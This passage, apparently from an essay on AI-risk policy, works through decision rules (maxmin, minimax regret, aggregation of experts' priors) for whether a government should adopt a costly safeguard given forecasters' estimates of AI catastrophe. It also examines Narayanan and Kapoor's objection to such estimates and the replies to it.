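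According to the same article, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years is "intolerable" under many risk-management frameworks. An official can use such a standard to justify acting without comparing costs. The safeguard's 2% threshold, in contrast, comes entirely from its price and effectiveness, so a risk well below the "intolerable" level can still be worth reducing.

### Combining experts' sets of priors

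So far, each forecaster has contributed one number. An expert might prefer to report a range, and the decision maker would then have to combine several sets of priors into one. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2011), in *Aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, study this problem for experts who all use maxmin and share the decision maker's utility function.

Their main axiom concerns averages. Suppose that every expert values an act f at least as highly as she values, on average, two other acts. The decision maker must then also value f at least as highly as the average of her own values for those two acts. The full axiom extends this to any number of acts and any weights, as long as the weights are the same for all the experts. They prove that the axiom holds exactly when the decision maker's set of priors has the form

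{λ₁p₁ + … + λₙpₙ : λ in Λ, and each pᵢ in Cᵢ}.

Here Cᵢ is expert i's set of priors, and λ is a list of weights, one for each expert, that add up to 1. The decision maker uses a closed, convex set Λ of these lists, so she does not have to choose one, and she considers every weighted average that they allow.

They also prove that the decision maker does not need to know the experts' priors. If each expert reports only an act's worst expected utility over that expert's own set, the decision maker can take the lowest weighted average of these reports that Λ allows. The result is the same as applying maxmin to the combined set.

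The axiom is stronger than unanimity, which requires only that the decision maker prefer one act to another when every expert does. Suppose one expert says the probability of catastrophe is at most 2%, and another says it is at least 2%. A decision maker who keeps only the overlap between their sets has a credence of exactly 2%. She respects unanimity, but she is now certain of the probability when neither expert was. Crès and colleagues regard such confidence as poorly justified, and their axiom excludes it. Hill proves in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions* that unanimity is enough to rule out every rule without a set of weights, if the decision maker needs one rule for every combination of sets the experts might report and her value for an act depends only on the experts' values for it.

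The theorem does not determine what Λ should contain. It can range from a single list of weights, where the decision maker adds no uncertainty of her own, to every possible list, where she considers any prior that at least one expert considers. Crès and colleagues point out that including every list ignores how many experts hold each view. The range for an event's probability runs from 0.1 to 0.4 whether nine experts say 0.4 and one says 0.1, or nine say 0.1 and one says 0.4.

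An intermediate set of weights can reflect how many experts hold each view. Suppose the decision maker limits each expert's weight to twice an equal share, or 0.2 in a group of ten. If nine experts say 0.4 and one says 0.1, the range runs from 0.34 to 0.4. If nine say 0.1 and one says 0.4, it runs from 0.1 to 0.16.

To apply the theorem to the tournament, treat each group's middle half as if it were one expert's set of priors. Let w be the weight on the AI experts. The highest probability the decision maker considers is then

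12% × w + 1% × (1 − w) = 1% + 11% × w.

This exceeds 2% when w is above 1/11, or about 9%. So under maxmin she adopts the safeguard if she allows the AI experts a weight of 10%, even if she also allows a weight of zero. Under minimax regret, she adopts it only if the midpoint of the range exceeds 2%. If the lowest weight she allows is zero, the highest must be above 3/11, or about 27%.

Crès and colleagues suggest reading a weight as the probability that an expert is right, although their model has no notion of an expert being right. They add that Λ may also reflect the decision maker's attitude to uncertainty. Someone who caps the AI experts' weight at 5% may think those experts are unlikely to be right, or may just not be very cautious. In either case her bound determines her choice, and nothing in the theorem supports 5% over 10%.

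The example also uses the data loosely. The participants gave single figures, so the range from 0.25% to 12% measures disagreement between them, not how unsure each of them was. An AI expert who answered 3% might have been comfortable with anything from 0.5% to 20%, and combining such ranges would produce a wider range than the one in the table.

### A safeguard that creates a risk of its own

The running example assumes that the safeguard can only help, but real measures might also do harm. A limit on AI development in one country could move the work to less careful developers elsewhere, or delay technology that would have protected people from another danger.

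Let q be the probability that the safeguard itself causes a catastrophe costing 1,000 units. If we count the two losses separately, the expected losses are

1,000p for declining, and 2 + 900p + 1,000q for adopting.

Take the AI experts' upper bound of 12% for p, and let V be the upper bound for q. Under maxmin, declining has a worst case of 120 units. If p and q can both be at their upper bounds, adopting has a worst case of

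2 + 108 + 1,000V = 110 + 1,000V.

Adopting the safeguard is better only if V is below 1%. A decision maker who thinks the original risk could be as high as 12% therefore rejects the safeguard if she thinks its own risk could be 1.5%.

For any upper bound U on the original risk, the choice switches from adopting to declining when V exceeds U/10 − 0.2%. That threshold is 0.1% when U is 3% and 1.8% when U is 20%. Under minimax regret, with p between 0.25% and 12% and q between zero and V, the largest regret is 10 units for declining and 1.75 + 1,000V for adopting. Adopting then loses its advantage when V reaches 0.825%, slightly below the 1% that the first formula gives for U = 12%.

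The forecasts described above give bounds for p but none for q. An analyst who leaves q out of the calculation sets V to zero. That is a very strong assumption about a new policy, and she may be making it only because nobody has run a survey about q.

Upper bounds on p and q may still not settle the choice, because the two might not be high together. Suppose the decision maker considers two models. In the first, AI is very dangerous and the safeguard is fairly safe, so p is 12% and q is 0.2%. In the second, AI is fairly safe and the safeguard does more harm, so p is 0.25% and q is 2%. The upper bound for q is 2%, twice the level that reversed the decision before. But adopting has a worst case of 2 + 108 + 2 = 112 units, against 120 for declining, so a maxmin decision maker adopts. She has to judge which combinations of p and q are credible, as well as how high each probability could be.

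### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep all these estimates out of policymaking. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and a forecaster's probability is not a reason unless something supports it, such as similar past events, a reliable theory or the forecaster's record.

Bounds on the probability of an asteroid catastrophe can be well supported because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture around the world. We have no comparable evidence for extinction caused by AI. We can learn little from animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of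 it.

Forecasters' track records do not help either, because standard scoring rules hardly penalize exaggerating small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, reliably showing that the first is better would take around 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score and around a trillion under the Brier score, both standard measures of accuracy.

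They calculate that the number of forecasts required under the logarithmic score is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the lowest probability the forecaster will report. So it would still take about a million forecasts to expose someone who never went below 3%, and that person would always favour the safeguard.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to prefer the higher end of her range. They acknowledge reasons why people might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive and set them aside. They argue that high estimates are the ones that need defending, because supporters of restrictions rely on them.

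Molly Hickman, who helped to analyse the tournament's data and later worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people who avoid probabilities still make claims about the future. They use words such as "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. She argues that giving numbers makes it clearer where people disagree and how each would react to news.

In one of Hickman's examples, someone puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and gives a 1% probability to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. Hickman suggests that if the attack happened, this person might raise the first estimate to one in a thousand. That would be inconsistent with the original estimates, because the probability that both events happen cannot exceed one in a million. After the attack, the estimate can be at most 0.000001/0.01, or one in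 10,000. The error supports Hickman's argument, since nobody could have found it if the person had only called the risk negligible.

Consistent figures can still be inaccurate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they deny that anyone has good grounds for the particular figures in this debate. Stating the figures clearly does not answer that objection.

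In a comment on their essay, Aryeh Englander agreed that the forecasts were unreliable but objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways", because if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. Englander also asked whether a policy that helps when the risk is negligible should be required to help when the risk is high.

### What range does their advice assume?

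Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit many estimates of the risk and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Hickman asked which estimates they meant. For the policies they favour, it may not matter. Suppose the safeguard also prevented 3 units of ordinary fraud. Its net benefit would be

100p − 2 + 3 = 100p + 1,

which is positive at every p. A decision maker could adopt it without setting any bounds, and someone who thought p was 40% would agree with someone who thought it was zero.

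Bounds matter when a policy fails their test. Without the extra benefit, the safeguard loses 2 units if p is zero. A maxmin decision maker would reject it only if the upper bound were 2% or less, and Narayanan and Kapoor never defend a bound that low. But their argument about legitimacy suggests a different rule, under which a government imposes a measure only if it is an improvement under every reasonable prior. The safeguard fails that rule whether the range is 0 to 12% or 0 to 60%, because it loses at the lower bound. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore reject it without calling high probabilities unreasonable.

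Under uncertainty, this rule favors whichever option is treated as the default. If the safeguard were already law and the government applied the same test to repeal, it would keep the safeguard, because repeal makes matters worse under every prior above 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the default should be freedom from restriction, not existing law. That is a political value that doesn't depend on an estimate of p.

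They do need a probability judgment for another claim, that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. In the two-sided example, the safeguard adds more risk than it removes when q is greater than p/10. If p is 3%, q has to be above 0.3%. This comparison is a probability judgment even if no one estimates p or q. Englander's objection is most convincing here, because if the evidence is too weak to support estimates of the risk from AI, it is hard to see how it could support this claim.

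In more recent work, the same researchers take a wide range of futures seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think AI may automate AI research, but do not assume this would lead to superintelligence. They also think that human and organisational change will determine how fast AI affects society, and that society's resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

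Many forms of resilience would pass the test from 2024. Backup systems for hospitals and power grids are useful in a storm as well as in an AI-enabled attack, so a government can justify some of them at any value of p. But once it has paid for the measures that ordinary emergencies justify, each further measure is worth its cost only if p is high enough, so the government still needs some view of p to decide how much to spend.

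### Scenarios of AI progress

The 2026 survey used scenarios to avoid asking for a single forecast about a very uncertain future. In its slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to estimate how much risk rapid progress adds, so the scenarios mainly describe what AI can do.

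The experts' medians of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress do not depend on how likely either scenario is. If the decision maker gives the rapid scenario a weight of w and the slow one the rest, her overall probability is roughly 2% + 8% × w, which is above the 2% threshold for any positive w. This conclusion is fragile because the slow median equals the threshold. If that median were 1%, an expected-utility calculation would favour the safeguard only if she gave rapid progress a weight of more than about 11%.

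Progress could also stall or go beyond the rapid scenario, but adding these possibilities would not change either robust rule's advice. If a stall meant no risk, the range would run from 0 to 10%, and its midpoint of 5% would still be well above 2%. A more extreme scenario with a higher probability of catastrophe would strengthen the case for adopting.

A more serious problem is that the estimates of 2% and 10% already include some protection that forecasters expect governments to provide. Some forecasters said they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A government deciding whether to adopt one of these measures needs to know the probability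 of catastrophe without it.

Climate researchers can approximate a baseline without mitigation by using scenarios that contain no new climate policy. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no equally clear baseline, because companies make their systems more reliable and controllable as a normal part of product development. Forecasters who imagine a world "without safety measures" may therefore have very different worlds in mind.

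The missing baseline can reverse a decision. Suppose a measure costs 18 units and removes nine-tenths of the risk, so it too breaks even at 2%. A forecaster thinks the government is as likely to adopt it as not, and puts the overall probability of catastrophe at 1.2%. If p is the probability without the measure, then

1.2% = 0.5p + 0.5 × 0.1p = 0.55p,

so p is about 2.2%. A minister who takes 1.2% to be the risk of doing nothing will reject the measure, although the forecaster's own beliefs imply that it is worth its price. The figure looks low to him partly because the forecaster thought he might say yes.
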